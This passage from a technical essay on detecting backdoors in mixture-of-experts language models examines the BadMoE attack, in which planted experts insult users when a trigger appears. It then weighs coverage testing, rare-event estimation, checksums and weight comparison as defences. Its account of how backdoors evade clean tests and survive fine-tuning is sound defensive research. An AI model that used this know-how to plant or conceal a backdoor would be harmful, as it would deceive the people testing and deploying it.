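A direct test of premise 3 would involve planting the same behaviour in high-usage and low-usage experts. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they compared ways of choosing the experts. Backdoors in high-usage experts worked on roughly 85 to 100 per cent of triggered inputs. Those in low-usage experts worked more often on some tasks, but that doesn't show they were better hidden. Performance on clean inputs is more relevant to concealment, and it was about the same whichever experts carried the backdoor, so a buyer comparing benchmark scores would have had no more reason to suspect a backdoor in high-usage experts than one in low-usage experts.

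The three models in the main experiments allow a rougher comparison, because their altered experts run at very different rates on ordinary prompts.

| Model | Usage rates of the two altered experts | Uniform share | Insults on 2,464 inputs without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 19.6% and 22.4% | 25% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 2.8% and 3.0% | 9.4% | 1 |
| OLMoE | 1.9% and 0.3% | 12.5% | 0 |

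In Mixtral, a typical 100-token prompt sends about 20 tokens to each altered expert. If rare use concealed the behaviour, it should have become visible in Mixtral before the other two models. The experts probably process about as many tokens on other subjects, since Marbut and colleagues note that Mixtral's developers found no subject-specific routing. Comparing three models that differ in many other ways can't establish that usage is irrelevant, but the counts give no evidence that rare use helps hide a backdoor.

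Wang and colleagues also planted the insult in the two OLMoE experts that are used little on Alpaca but more than any others on SAMSum, and asked the model to summarise SAMSum dialogues without the trigger. The model scored 35.07 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, against 34.89 for a model fine-tuned only on clean data. A tester who used these dialogues would have run each altered expert on more than half of the tokens, but the summaries would still have seemed normal.

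The same model produced the insult on 499 of 500 triggered Alpaca prompts. The model rarely uses the two experts on Alpaca prompts, so the figure doesn't show that the trigger also works in text where it uses them often. ROUGE-1 is also poorly suited to detecting stray insults, because it averages over all the summaries and an insult in one out of a hundred would hardly change it.

### What the tests of cause show

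A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour without the usual input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that replace a network's internal values, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that neither property implies the other. Wang and colleagues tested for both, using 200 inputs per model in each condition. The table gives the number of inputs on which the insult appeared.

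| Condition | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present, no intervention | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Trigger present, altered experts given their original weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger present, altered experts silenced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger present, two other experts given their original weights | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Trigger present, two other experts silenced | 197 | 198 | 199 |
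| No trigger, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No trigger, altered experts forced to run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The altered experts were clearly necessary for the backdoor. Silencing two other experts left it intact, so the effect does not come from disabling just any pair. Restoring two other experts to their original weights is a much weaker control. The attack never changed those experts, so restoring them changes nothing and the counts are identical to those without an intervention.

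For the last row, Wang and colleagues took inputs without the trigger and made the router pick the altered experts at the positions a trigger would occupy, keeping the number of active experts and their total weight the same. The insult never appeared on any of the 200 inputs, so running the experts was not enough to produce it, though the true rate could still be as high as 1.9 per cent. The triggers are only two tokens long, so the experts also ran at far fewer positions than they did on the SAMSum dialogues.

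Heimersheim and Nanda's example of an AND circuit has the same pattern. In it, a component C responds only when both A and B are active. Disabling either one stops the response, but activating A alone does not produce it. In BadMoE, A could be the altered experts and B a token vector that carries information about the trigger. An altered expert that receives an ordinary vector gives a harmless output.

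A stricter test of sufficiency would copy the altered experts' outputs from a run with the trigger into a run without it. If the insult then appeared, those outputs would be enough to cause it. Wang and colleagues forced only the choice of experts, so their result does not show how much of the response depends on the attention modules, which the attack also changed.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports claims only about the change it makes, on the prompts tested. By that standard, the disabling tests support premise 2, because they changed what the suspect experts computed and the planted behaviour vanished. They don't provide evidence about premise 3, since an expert that runs often can be just as necessary as one that runs rarely. The forced-routing test does, because it made the experts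 run more than usual, and this exposed nothing.

### Triggers that ignore the routing

The ordinary triggers that Wang and colleagues used for comparison were often as well concealed as BadMoE's. One was a short phrase representing the circumstances in which a model is deployed. In Mixtral and OLMoE, it succeeded on 95 to 100 per cent of inputs in the two film-review tasks and the news task, but on only 40 to 55 per cent of tweets. Clean accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points below that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. But these backdoors were trained into the same experts as BadMoE's, so they don't show how well a backdoor would be hidden outside rarely used parts. The first version of the paper includes an experiment that separates the trigger from the location a little better, by replacing the routing-aware trigger with a rare word and keeping the same experts. The success rate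 on news topics fell by about 4 percentage points in Mixtral and 11 in OLMoE, so matching the trigger to the experts made the attack more reliable but wasn't essential to it.

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* suggests that a backdoor in a sparse model might also be hard to find because the routes of particular inputs are difficult to trace or interpret. This could be true whether experts are used often or rarely.

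Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, which is enough to explain why they find nothing in any of these cases, including the dense models. It also explains why running the altered experts thousands of times on ordinary text doesn't reveal the backdoor. Rare use might still help an attacker by reducing the harm to performance on clean inputs or by protecting the backdoor from later training.

### Less interference with clean behaviour

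Because an altered expert directly disturbs only the tokens that reach it, its usage rate limits the average disturbance to the layer's output. If c_i is the average of α_i‖Δ_i‖, the weighted change in expert i's output, over the tokens in D on which it runs, then

$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{t \in D} \lVert \Delta h(q_t) \rVert \le \sum_{i \in A} u_i(D)\, c_i$$

An expert that runs on 0.3 per cent of tokens can disturb only about a fortieth as many tokens as one that runs on 12.5 per cent. An attacker's clumsy change to the rarely used expert is therefore less likely to lower the model's benchmark scores, at least on texts like those in D.

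The experimental support is mixed. In the first version of the BadMoE paper, altering two randomly chosen experts noticeably lowered OLMoE's clean accuracy on news topics but left Mixtral's stable. Wang and colleagues thought OLMoE relies more on specialised experts, so an attack on active ones does more harm. The later comparison found similar clean scores whichever experts they chose.

Changing every expert in a layer can make an attack much easier to notice. Wang and colleagues tested a version of BadEdit that does this, adapted from an attack designed for dense models. OLMoE's clean accuracy on news topics fell to 25 per cent, the same as guessing among four topics, compared with 92.6 per cent after clean fine-tuning. This suggests that an attacker gains from altering few experts, but not necessarily from choosing rarely used ones. BadEdit also changes the weights differently, which may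 account for some of the damage.

Redundancy may explain why frequently used experts can carry a backdoor without an obvious loss in performance. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked whether an expert's usage rate predicts how much the model relies on it when it runs. They tested five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 token positions per layer, they silenced the expert with the highest overall usage rate among those the router had picked, and then separately the one with the lowest. Silencing the more used expert did not reliably harm next-token prediction more than silencing the less used one in any layer tested.

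They also silenced several of OLMoE's eight active experts at once. In five of the first ten layers, silencing seven of the eight raised the prediction loss by less than 0.083 on average, which corresponds to a fall of about 8 per cent in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer, silencing just two raised the loss by 0.155, a fall of about 14 per cent. Wang and colleagues attacked layer 6 of OLMoE, which is in the part of the model where silencing experts has less effect.

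These results don't refute the interference argument. Engmann and colleagues measured an expert's importance on a token it processes, while the formula above also counts how many tokens it processes. Silencing an expert at one position is also milder than making it give a large wrong output throughout a text. But if the model can do without most of its active experts in some layers, an attacker doesn't need a rarely used expert there to keep clean performance close to normal.

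### Less change under later training

Rare use could also help a backdoor to survive. Suppose that a company fine-tunes the model on clean data, and let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the planted response to the trigger. Zhan and colleagues approximate the effect of one small training step as

$$L_{\text{after}} \approx L_{\text{before}} - \eta \sum_j g_j^{\text{backdoor}}\, g_j^{\text{clean}}$$

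where j runs over the model's weights, η is the size of the step, and the two gradients describe how the backdoor loss and the clean-data loss change with each weight. If an expert never runs on the clean data, the clean gradient is zero for all its weights. Those terms drop out, and the step neither weakens nor strengthens the part of the backdoor in that expert. Steps in other parts of the model can still disrupt it, for example by changing the vectors that the expert receives.

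*ATAAT* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that control robots. It proposes that a backdoor persists in weights that are dormant on clean data because later clean training barely updates them. An experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a dense model, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) gives the idea some support. The backdoor's success rate was 67 per cent after further training of the whole model on other tasks, and 100 per cent with a method that froze some of the parameters. But the rate was also 100 per cent when the researchers trained the whole model and mixed in clean examples from the original task, so a backdoor can evidently survive without being in weights that training leaves alone.

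BadMoE mostly survived clean fine-tuning in Mixtral, where its success rate fell from 100 to 98.5 per cent. Three backdoors with ordinary triggers fell from 96.5–99 per cent to 76–90 per cent. After a longer run on 4,000 clean examples, BadMoE still worked 92.5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the altered experts receive less routing weight on clean inputs and so get fewer relevant updates.

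Mixtral is a poor test of whether rare use protects a backdoor, because its altered experts each run on about a fifth of ordinary tokens. Also, if the ordinary triggers were trained into the same experts here as in the main comparison, low usage would have protected them as much as it protected BadMoE's. Something else about the backdoors would then have to explain why BadMoE's lasted better.

Some backdoors may survive fine-tuning because they were stronger to begin with. Zhan and colleagues varied how firmly a model linked the trigger to the planted response, while keeping the average fit between the two gradients roughly constant. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors worked on 23 per cent of triggered inputs and the strongest on up to 95 per cent. To test whether rare use itself helps a backdoor survive, researchers would have to plant equally strong backdoors in two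 copies of the same model, one in frequently used experts and the other in rarely used ones, then fine-tune both copies on the same clean data.

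## Testing by coverage

According to Premise 4, exercising or inspecting a model's rarely used parts would expose a backdoor in them. To exercise those parts, a tester needs to know how much of the model the tests have reached, which software engineers call coverage. In an ordinary program, the simplest measure is the share of statements that run at least once during the tests. In a sparse model, a tester can measure the share of experts, sets of experts or routes reached, or the share of possible triggers tried.

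The table shows how quickly this gets out of hand for OLMoE, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| What to cover | How many there are | Most that a million tokens could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in one layer | 64 | 100% |
| Pairs of experts in one layer | 2,016 | 100% |
| Sets of eight experts in one layer | 4.4 billion | 0.02% |
| Routes through all 16 layers | about 10¹⁵⁴ | practically none |
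| Two-token triggers | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |
| Three-token triggers | 125 trillion | 0.0000008% |

There are fewer short triggers than routes, but the triggers are harder to cover in practice because a tester doesn't know how long the trigger is, or even whether it is a particular wording.

### Reaching every expert

Let n_i(D) be the number of tokens in a test set D for which the router picks expert i. The expert coverage of a layer with N experts is

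$$C_m(D) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, n_i(D) \ge m \,\right]$$

where m is the number of runs that the tester requires. With m = 1, an expert counts as covered if it ran at all.

If tokens were independent, an expert with usage rate u would run at least once in n tokens with probability 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ. The least used expert that Wang and colleagues altered in OLMoE had a usage rate of 0.3 per cent on ordinary prompts, so it would run at least once in 1,000 tokens with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Kimi K3 has 82,432 routed experts, but if each had a usage rate of at least 0.3 per cent, about 4,800 independent tokens would give a 95 per cent chance of running them all.

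Real tokens are not independent. Neighbouring tokens share a subject, a language and a format, and attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vectors that the router scores. *MoE-Spec* (2026) measured how concentrated OLMoE's routing was over groups of 63 candidate tokens for continuing a text. Eight of the 64 experts received more than 90 per cent of the routing probability on programming problems, while 24 experts were needed to reach that share on news summaries.

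Suppose an expert runs on 30 per cent of the tokens in one prompt out of every hundred, and on none in the other 99. Its overall usage rate is still 0.3 per cent, but a test of ten 100-token prompts, or 1,000 tokens, would have only about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including a prompt that activates it. The tester would need about 300 prompts, or 30,000 tokens, for a 95 per cent chance. The number of different prompts therefore matters more than the number of tokens.

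*MoE-Sieve* (2026) reports that 28.5 per cent of OLMoE's routed experts received less than half of the uniform share, meaning under 6.25 per cent of tokens. The proportion of experts below half of the uniform share was 11 per cent in a DeepSeek model and 5.2 per cent in a Qwen model. Most of these experts would still run many times in a modest test. To reach the rest, a tester should add new kinds of text before adding more of the same.

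### Combinations of experts

Mixtral has only 28 possible pairs of experts per layer, so a tester could cover them all. In OLMoE, a million tokens could cover at most one in 4,400 of the possible sets of eight experts per layer.

Software testers handle this problem with combinatorial testing, which covers every pair or triple of settings instead of every full combination. The same approach would work for experts. Each token in OLMoE runs 28 pairs of experts per layer, so a million tokens would run each of the 2,016 pairs about 13,900 times on average. In Kimi K3, the same number of tokens would run each of the 400,960 pairs an average of about 300 times, and each of the 119 million triples about five times. Because routing is uneven, many triples would never run. Covering every pair would be a reasonable target for someone worried about bad behaviour that appears only when two particular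 experts run together.

Even developers can test only a tiny fraction of routes. Gu and colleagues note that a large training run uses around 10¹³ tokens, while the model they studied has about 10²⁹ possible routes. Running that many tokens through the model could cover at most one route in 10¹⁶.

### Trying every trigger

A trigger of n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens has Vⁿ possible forms. If V = 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers, and each added token multiplies the number by 50,000. At 1,000 candidates a second, testing all the two-token triggers would take 29 days, and testing all the three-token ones would take about 4,000 years. Packing many candidates into each prompt would save time, but the model might not respond to a trigger surrounded by thousands of unrelated words.

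The attacker can lengthen the trigger with little effect on clean accuracy or attack success. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of trigger tokens on the news task, both changed by no more than 2 per cent, although longer triggers took more time to find.

These counts also apply only to triggers that are fixed strings. The year in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment and the file paths in Hu and colleagues' study were ordinary features of a prompt. A condition such as "the user works for a particular company" can be expressed in many ways, and a tester has no finite list of such conditions to work through. The tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy for an insult but hard for a subtle security hole in 300 lines of code.

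### Neuron coverage and its critics

Coverage testing of neural networks began with DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues presented in 2017. They defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which their outputs differ, while also trying to activate new neurons. *TensorFuzz* (2018) then applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. This software testing technique makes many small changes to inputs and keeps the changed inputs that reach a new internal state.

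Neuron coverage proved too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and reports faults that remained after coverage reached 100 per cent. Activating a neuron once tests very little, because its effect depends on its value and on the values of its neighbours, whereas a statement in a program does much the same thing each time it runs.

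Researchers responded with finer measures. One divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts the sections reached. Boundary coverage takes the highest and lowest values each neuron reached in training and counts how many of these limits at least one test input goes beyond. Others look at combinations of neurons. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) questioned the whole approach, arguing that inputs that cause errors are spread throughout the regions these measures define. If so, a tester can reach every region and still miss most of the errors.

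Neural Coverage, a leading recent measure, summarises how neurons in a layer vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that its value can depend on the order of the tests and can fall when a tester adds more of them. Because it can fall as testing proceeds, testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

### Coverage in language models

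The first obstacle to measuring coverage in language models is the amount of data to store. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store a model's internal values for 8,000 queries, or about 650 megabytes per query. They therefore ruled out measures such as boundary coverage, which require every neuron's range over the training data. Expert coverage needs much less storage, since a tester keeps only one counter per expert.

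Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough study so far, *Antidote or Placebo?*. They applied seven coverage measures to dense language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. To test whether coverage responds to errors, they made small changes to correctly answered inputs and separated the changed inputs that caused wrong answers from those that did not. They then added each group to the original test set and compared the increases in coverage.

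Harmless and harmful changes raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In Llama-type models, for example, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.1 with the harmful ones. Across all the comparisons, the errors added only about 0.3 points on average, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for inputs that cause errors, generating 10,000 inputs with each strategy.

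| How the search chose inputs to develop further | Inputs that caused an error |
|---|---|
| At random | 15.89% |
| Neuron coverage | 16.04% |
| Boundary coverage | 18.15% |
| Strong activation (upper boundary only) | 18.01% |
| All three measures | 20.45% |

The gain from plain neuron coverage is 15 inputs in 10,000, which is well within chance. The combined gain is too large to be chance, so coverage can help somewhat in finding ordinary errors. Backdoors are harder to find this way, because small changes to an ordinary sentence often cause errors but are very unlikely to produce a particular trigger.

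The method would be even less sensitive to short triggers because the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in an input. If a neuron responded only to a two-token trigger in a 100-token text, averaging would divide its activation by 50. *LeCov* (2024) avoids this dilution by tracking neurons at each step of generation, with one measure for neurons that activate at any step and another for those that activate repeatedly.

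A newer approach drops neurons and measures coverage of ideas related to safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, run a small set of harmful prompts through a model and find the main directions in which its internal vectors vary. For a new prompt x, the activation of concept j is

$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\left(h(x) - \mu_0\right)$$

where h(x) is the prompt's vector in a chosen layer, μ₀ is the average vector for the harmful set, and v_j is one of the directions. Six measures then count how well a test set covers the concepts, separately and in combination. Wei and colleagues want coverage to rise when a tester adds a new kind of jailbreak, and to stay the same when the tester adds a paraphrase or a harmless prompt.

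This suits tests of refusal much better than raw neuron counts do. However, it would work poorly for finding hidden triggers, because a trigger can be a harmless phrase or a date. By design, a harmless-looking prompt should add nothing to the score, even if it sets off a backdoor.

Nobody appears to have published a coverage measure for mixture-of-experts models, or to have tested any coverage measure on a backdoor planted in a language model. Expert and pair coverage, as defined here, are simple extensions of older ideas and have no experimental record as detectors.

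### A backdoored image classifier with full coverage

One relevant experiment used a much smaller network. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 60,000 images, 600 of which contained a small white square in the corner. The trained model classified almost any digit with the square as a 7. It was correct on 98.6 per cent of ordinary images but only 10.4 per cent of images with the square, about the share that were actually sevens.

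The researchers then measured coverage on sets of 1,000 test images. Plain neuron coverage was already 100 per cent without any triggered images, so replacing a tenth of the images with triggered ones couldn't raise it. A tester who stopped at full coverage would have finished without ever activating the backdoor.

Five finer settings did respond to the triggered images. The clearest signal came from neurons exceeding their usual limits. In the clean set, no more than about one image exceeded any given limit. When 100 of the 1,000 images contained the trigger, about 65 images exceeded a single limit. The backdoor evidently pushed at least one neuron into an unusual state.

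But the test set in this experiment already contained triggered images. With 100 of them in the set, the model's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 89.6 per cent, so a tester would have noticed the problem from the wrong answers alone. The experiment does not show whether a search for unusual neuron values could find the trigger from clean images.

In *CatchBackdoor*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried something close to that on small image classifiers. They start from the neurons that matter most for an ordinary image, search for changes to the image that increase those neurons' influence, and check whether the resulting images mostly receive the same label. The method searches for a trigger, so its success doesn't show that high coverage makes a test set adequate. It also assumes a single target label, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

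### A clean test of a backdoored model

The best evidence of what ordinary testing proves about sparse language models comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested BadMoE on 2,464 inputs without the trigger. They used 300 multilingual examples, 164 programming problems, 500 chat prompts, 100 long documents and 1,400 examples from seven other datasets, and chose how many of each to use before running the models. OLMoE and Mixtral never produced the planted insult, and DeepSeek-MoE produced it once, on a news item.

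Zero cases in n inputs don't prove that the true rate is zero. With the method that Wang and colleagues used, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about

$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}$$

which gives 0.16 per cent for 2,464 inputs. At that rate, the chance of seeing no insults in the test would be about 2 per cent. A model with a false positive rate just below the limit could still insult about 1,500 users in a million ordinary requests.

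The bound also applies only to this mixture of inputs. Finding no cases in the 100 long documents is consistent with a rate of up to 3.7 per cent for such documents, and finding none in the programming problems is consistent with a rate of up to 2.3 per cent. For a company that wanted to use the model only for programming, the relevant bound would be 2.3 per cent, which is much higher than the overall figure.

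Testing more inputs would tighten the bound but wouldn't help the tester find the backdoor. The OLMoE checkpoint produced no insults in this test, yet it produced one on nearly every prompt that contained the trigger. An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random from a benchmark, so a low rate on benchmark prompts doesn't limit how often the behaviour appears when someone provokes it deliberately.

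A coverage requirement wouldn't have changed the result. The altered experts in Mixtral already ran on about a fifth of ordinary tokens, and forcing them to run on inputs without the trigger produced no insults. Wang and colleagues also counted expert use on 800 film reviews that all contained the trigger. Even then, the altered experts ran less often than the median expert, so a simple log of expert use would not have identified them.

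The first half of premise 4 therefore fails for BadMoE. A test has to activate an altered expert to reveal the backdoor, but that expert also has to receive the trigger.

### Estimating behaviour that is too rare to sample

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability p, a tester needs about 3/p random inputs. If p is one in a million, that is about three million inputs. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such probabilities from fewer samples.

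Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two approaches on small transformers. One is importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability under the altered sampling, the estimate is

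$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\, \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the model gives the rare output on } x_j\right]$$

In importance sampling, if the tester makes a certain input 1,000 times as common as usual, each success on it counts as only a thousandth. The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's final scores on ordinary inputs and estimates how often the rare output would score highest. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

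Both approaches require the tester to specify the output in advance, which is a serious limitation when nobody knows what an attacker has planted. Importance sampling works well when some inputs come close to producing the rare output, because the search can move towards them. But if half of a trigger has no more effect than an ordinary word, finding that half doesn't help guide the search to the rest. Extrapolation has a similar weakness, since a backdoor that doesn't affect the scores on ordinary inputs has no effect on the distribution fitted to them.

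Even a perfect estimate of the probability that a random input triggers a backdoor can be falsely reassuring, because an attacker can produce the behaviour at will. In a random sequence of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of a given two-token trigger appearing is about 31 in 2.5 billion, or one in 80 million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to forecast bad behaviour in large deployments. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with a specified bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate it to a set of queries up to 1,000 times larger.

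Such a forecast is useful for failures that vary by degree, such as a model that gives dangerous help a little more readily with some wordings than with others. A good backdoor goes from almost never firing to almost always firing when the trigger appears, and results from untriggered queries needn't show any trend towards that jump. The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble those in the test, but an attacker chooses a query because the tester is unlikely to have tried it. Methods like these could help with a backdoor that occasionally fires without its trigger, or one whose trigger partly works in other wordings.

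### Testing the version that people will run

A test result applies to a particular set of weights running on a particular system. Companies often store weights at lower precision to save memory, a step called quantization. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantizing to four bits changes nearly every weight slightly.

Compressing a model can change how well a backdoor works. Wang and colleagues quantized backdoored versions of Mixtral to four-bit precision and measured how often the trigger still produced the planted insult. The success rate of BadEdit, the attack that alters every expert in a layer, rose from 57.5 to 82 per cent, while BadMoE's fell from 100 to 99 per cent. Testing the BadEdit trigger only on the original weights would have underestimated how well it works in the compressed model.

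Coverage can also change, because the rounding differences described earlier can alter which experts the router picks. Testers should therefore use the same precision, software and hardware as the deployed model, and repeat at least part of the test when any of these changes.

### Where coverage does help

Measuring coverage is a good way to find gaps in a test set. In the study by Usman and colleagues, one neuron in the digit classifier never activated. Either the network didn't need it or the tests had missed its function, and accuracy alone couldn't have revealed the gap. They also measured coverage for a network that tracks an aircraft's position on a runway. Its test images, which came from a simulator, reached only 62 per cent of the neurons' value ranges, compared with 85 to 99 per cent for standard image sets on other networks. This suggests that the simulated images weren't varied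 enough.

Ren and colleagues found that coverage in language models rose with the number of categories of input in the test set in 30 of 33 comparisons. In a sparse model, an expert with no recorded runs might likewise mean that the test set lacks a language or subject. It would be sensible to set a minimum number of runs per expert, spread over many different texts, and to add material until nearly all experts reach it.

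Coverage testing is also good for finding accidental faults. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* notes that TensorFuzz quickly finds numerical errors, such as a calculation that returns an invalid number. An expert corrupted by a damaged file or a quantization mistake is likely to produce wrong output on most tokens it receives, even without a trigger. The fault could go unnoticed if the test set never reaches that expert, but a few dozen runs of the expert would probably expose it.

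## Inspecting the weights

Inspecting a model's weights has a clear advantage over testing the model, because the inspector doesn't need the trigger. The altered weights are in the file whether or not anyone triggers the planted behaviour.

An inspector who has a trusted reference can often easily tell whether and where the weights have changed. Judging whether the changes are harmful is much harder, even with a reference. Without one, the inspector can only look for weights that seem unusual.

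### What checksums and signatures settle

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If a downloaded checkpoint has the same checksum as the developer's release, the files are therefore identical and no redistributor has added a backdoor. Changing even a single weight, in an expert that no test activates, would alter the checksum, whereas statistical analysis of the weights can't rule out such a change.

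Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum comparison is only as reliable as the source of the expected checksum. A redistributor can publish a correct checksum for an altered file. A digital signature helps by tying the file to a key that only the developer holds. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records that also list a model's earlier versions and fine-tuning steps. They caution that such a record shows who signed a model and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is safe. A developer would sign a backdoored model in good faith if its training data had been poisoned or an employee had tampered with the weights.

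Checksums are also little help with legitimately modified models. Fine-tuning and quantization both change the file, so its checksum no longer matches the original's, and a mismatch shows only that the files differ. A company that needs a quantized model can avoid this problem by verifying the original and quantizing it in-house. For a mixture-of-experts model, a separate checksum for each expert would show which experts had changed.

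### Comparing a model with a trusted reference

An inspector who has the reference can subtract its weights from the suspect's:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

Wang and colleagues tested how much such a comparison reveals about BadMoE. They compared a Mixtral model that had a backdoor for the news task in two experts of one layer with a model fine-tuned in a matching way on clean data. The two altered experts had the largest weight changes. Ranking experts by how much the size of their outputs changed on ordinary prompts also identified both.

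The two altered experts were easy to find in this case because BadMoE leaves the other 254 experts' weights unchanged. If a supplier had fine-tuned the whole model, every expert would differ from the reference, and the inspector would have to pick out two suspicious changes among 256.

The size of the weight change did not show whether it was harmful. Across six settings, the median ratio of the size of BadMoE's change to that of the harmless one was 1.001, and BadMoE's change was larger in only three of them.

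The experts' outputs were more informative. Wang and colleagues ran 200 ordinary prompts through the backdoored model and the harmlessly fine-tuned one, and scored how far each model departed from the reference on each prompt. They summarised the results with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

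$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\left[S_{\text{backdoored}} > S_{\text{clean}}\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left[S_{\text{backdoored}} = S_{\text{clean}}\right]$$

If two backdoored cases score 5 and 3 and two clean ones score 4 and 1, the backdoored case scores higher in three of the four backdoored-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the inspector compares with the reference | AUROC | Backdoored cases caught | False alarms |
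|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the experts' outputs | 0.883 | 55% | 1% |
| How often the router picks each expert | 0.494 | 7.5% | 9% |
| The router's probabilities | 0.427 | 3% | 6% |
| All three combined | 0.729 | 13% | 8.5% |

The routing measures did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because BadMoE doesn't alter the router and these prompts didn't contain the trigger. Output size was a useful signal, and combining it with the routing measures only added noise.

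The 55 per cent is a share of prompts, not models, and the figures appear to come from a single pair of checkpoints. Averaging the scores over all 200 prompts would probably distinguish these two models quite reliably. But another harmless fine-tune might change the experts' outputs as much as BadMoE did, and only a comparison with many harmless fine-tunes could show how often that happens.

The location of a change in the weights can be a clue to a backdoor. An honest supplier who adapts a model to sort news stories has little reason to train two experts that seldom run on news. Their rare use therefore makes the change look more suspicious, which is the opposite of premise 3. This clue is unreliable because backdoors in frequently used experts work nearly as well.

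Tanveer's comparisons of dense models show a similar gap between finding a change and judging it. In one copy of Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the attack changed about 0.0002 per cent of the weights. The copy's next-token predictions on eight fixed prompts were almost identical to the original's. But the change stood out clearly in the weights, where one row was 226 standard deviations above the average change. A check for such outliers flagged both altered matrices, while a spectral check, which looks for changes concentrated in a few directions, flagged only one.

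But two other altered models had outliers of 92 and 105 standard deviations even though the planted output didn't appear when Tanveer tested them. Harmless fine-tuning also produced anomalies. An inspector can therefore infer from an extreme outlier that someone made a concentrated change, but not what the change does.

### Working out what a change does

Whether a change is harmful depends partly on what the customer asked for. If a company hires a contractor to move its code to a new web address, a model that rewrites addresses is doing what the company asked for. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, therefore gives the language model that inspects the weights a short brief on what the fine-tuning should change. A script turns the weight difference into one page of text, and the language model uses the page and the brief to decide whether the update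 does anything else that matters for security.

The script relies on the fact that a language model scores each possible next token by comparing an internal vector with a vector for that token. The same comparison works on a direction in which the weights have changed. The script splits the change in each matrix that writes to the model's internal vectors into its main directions,

$$\Delta W = \sum_{r} s_r\, u_r\, v_r^{\top}$$

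where s_r is the strength of direction r and u_r is the direction in which the matrix's output changes. After adjusting u_r for the model's final scaling step, the script multiplies it by each token's vector. The tokens with the most extreme results are those that the change affects most. A second table on the page covers the last feed-forward network. For each token in some example answers, it lists the tokens that the update makes this network favour more.

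Bulut tested the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small dense model. The main backdoor made generated code send its web requests to an address with a different ending. On many pages, one row showed the new ending rising exactly where the model would normally write the old one.

| Update under review | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoored, with the telltale rows removed from the page | 0 of 47 |
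| Backdoored, with the same number of other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored, with a brief that permits the new address | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoored through a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

The reviewing model correctly described the change in all 40 cases it caught. The rows with removed evidence show that it was reading the page rather than guessing, and the permissive brief shows that it took the customer's request into account.

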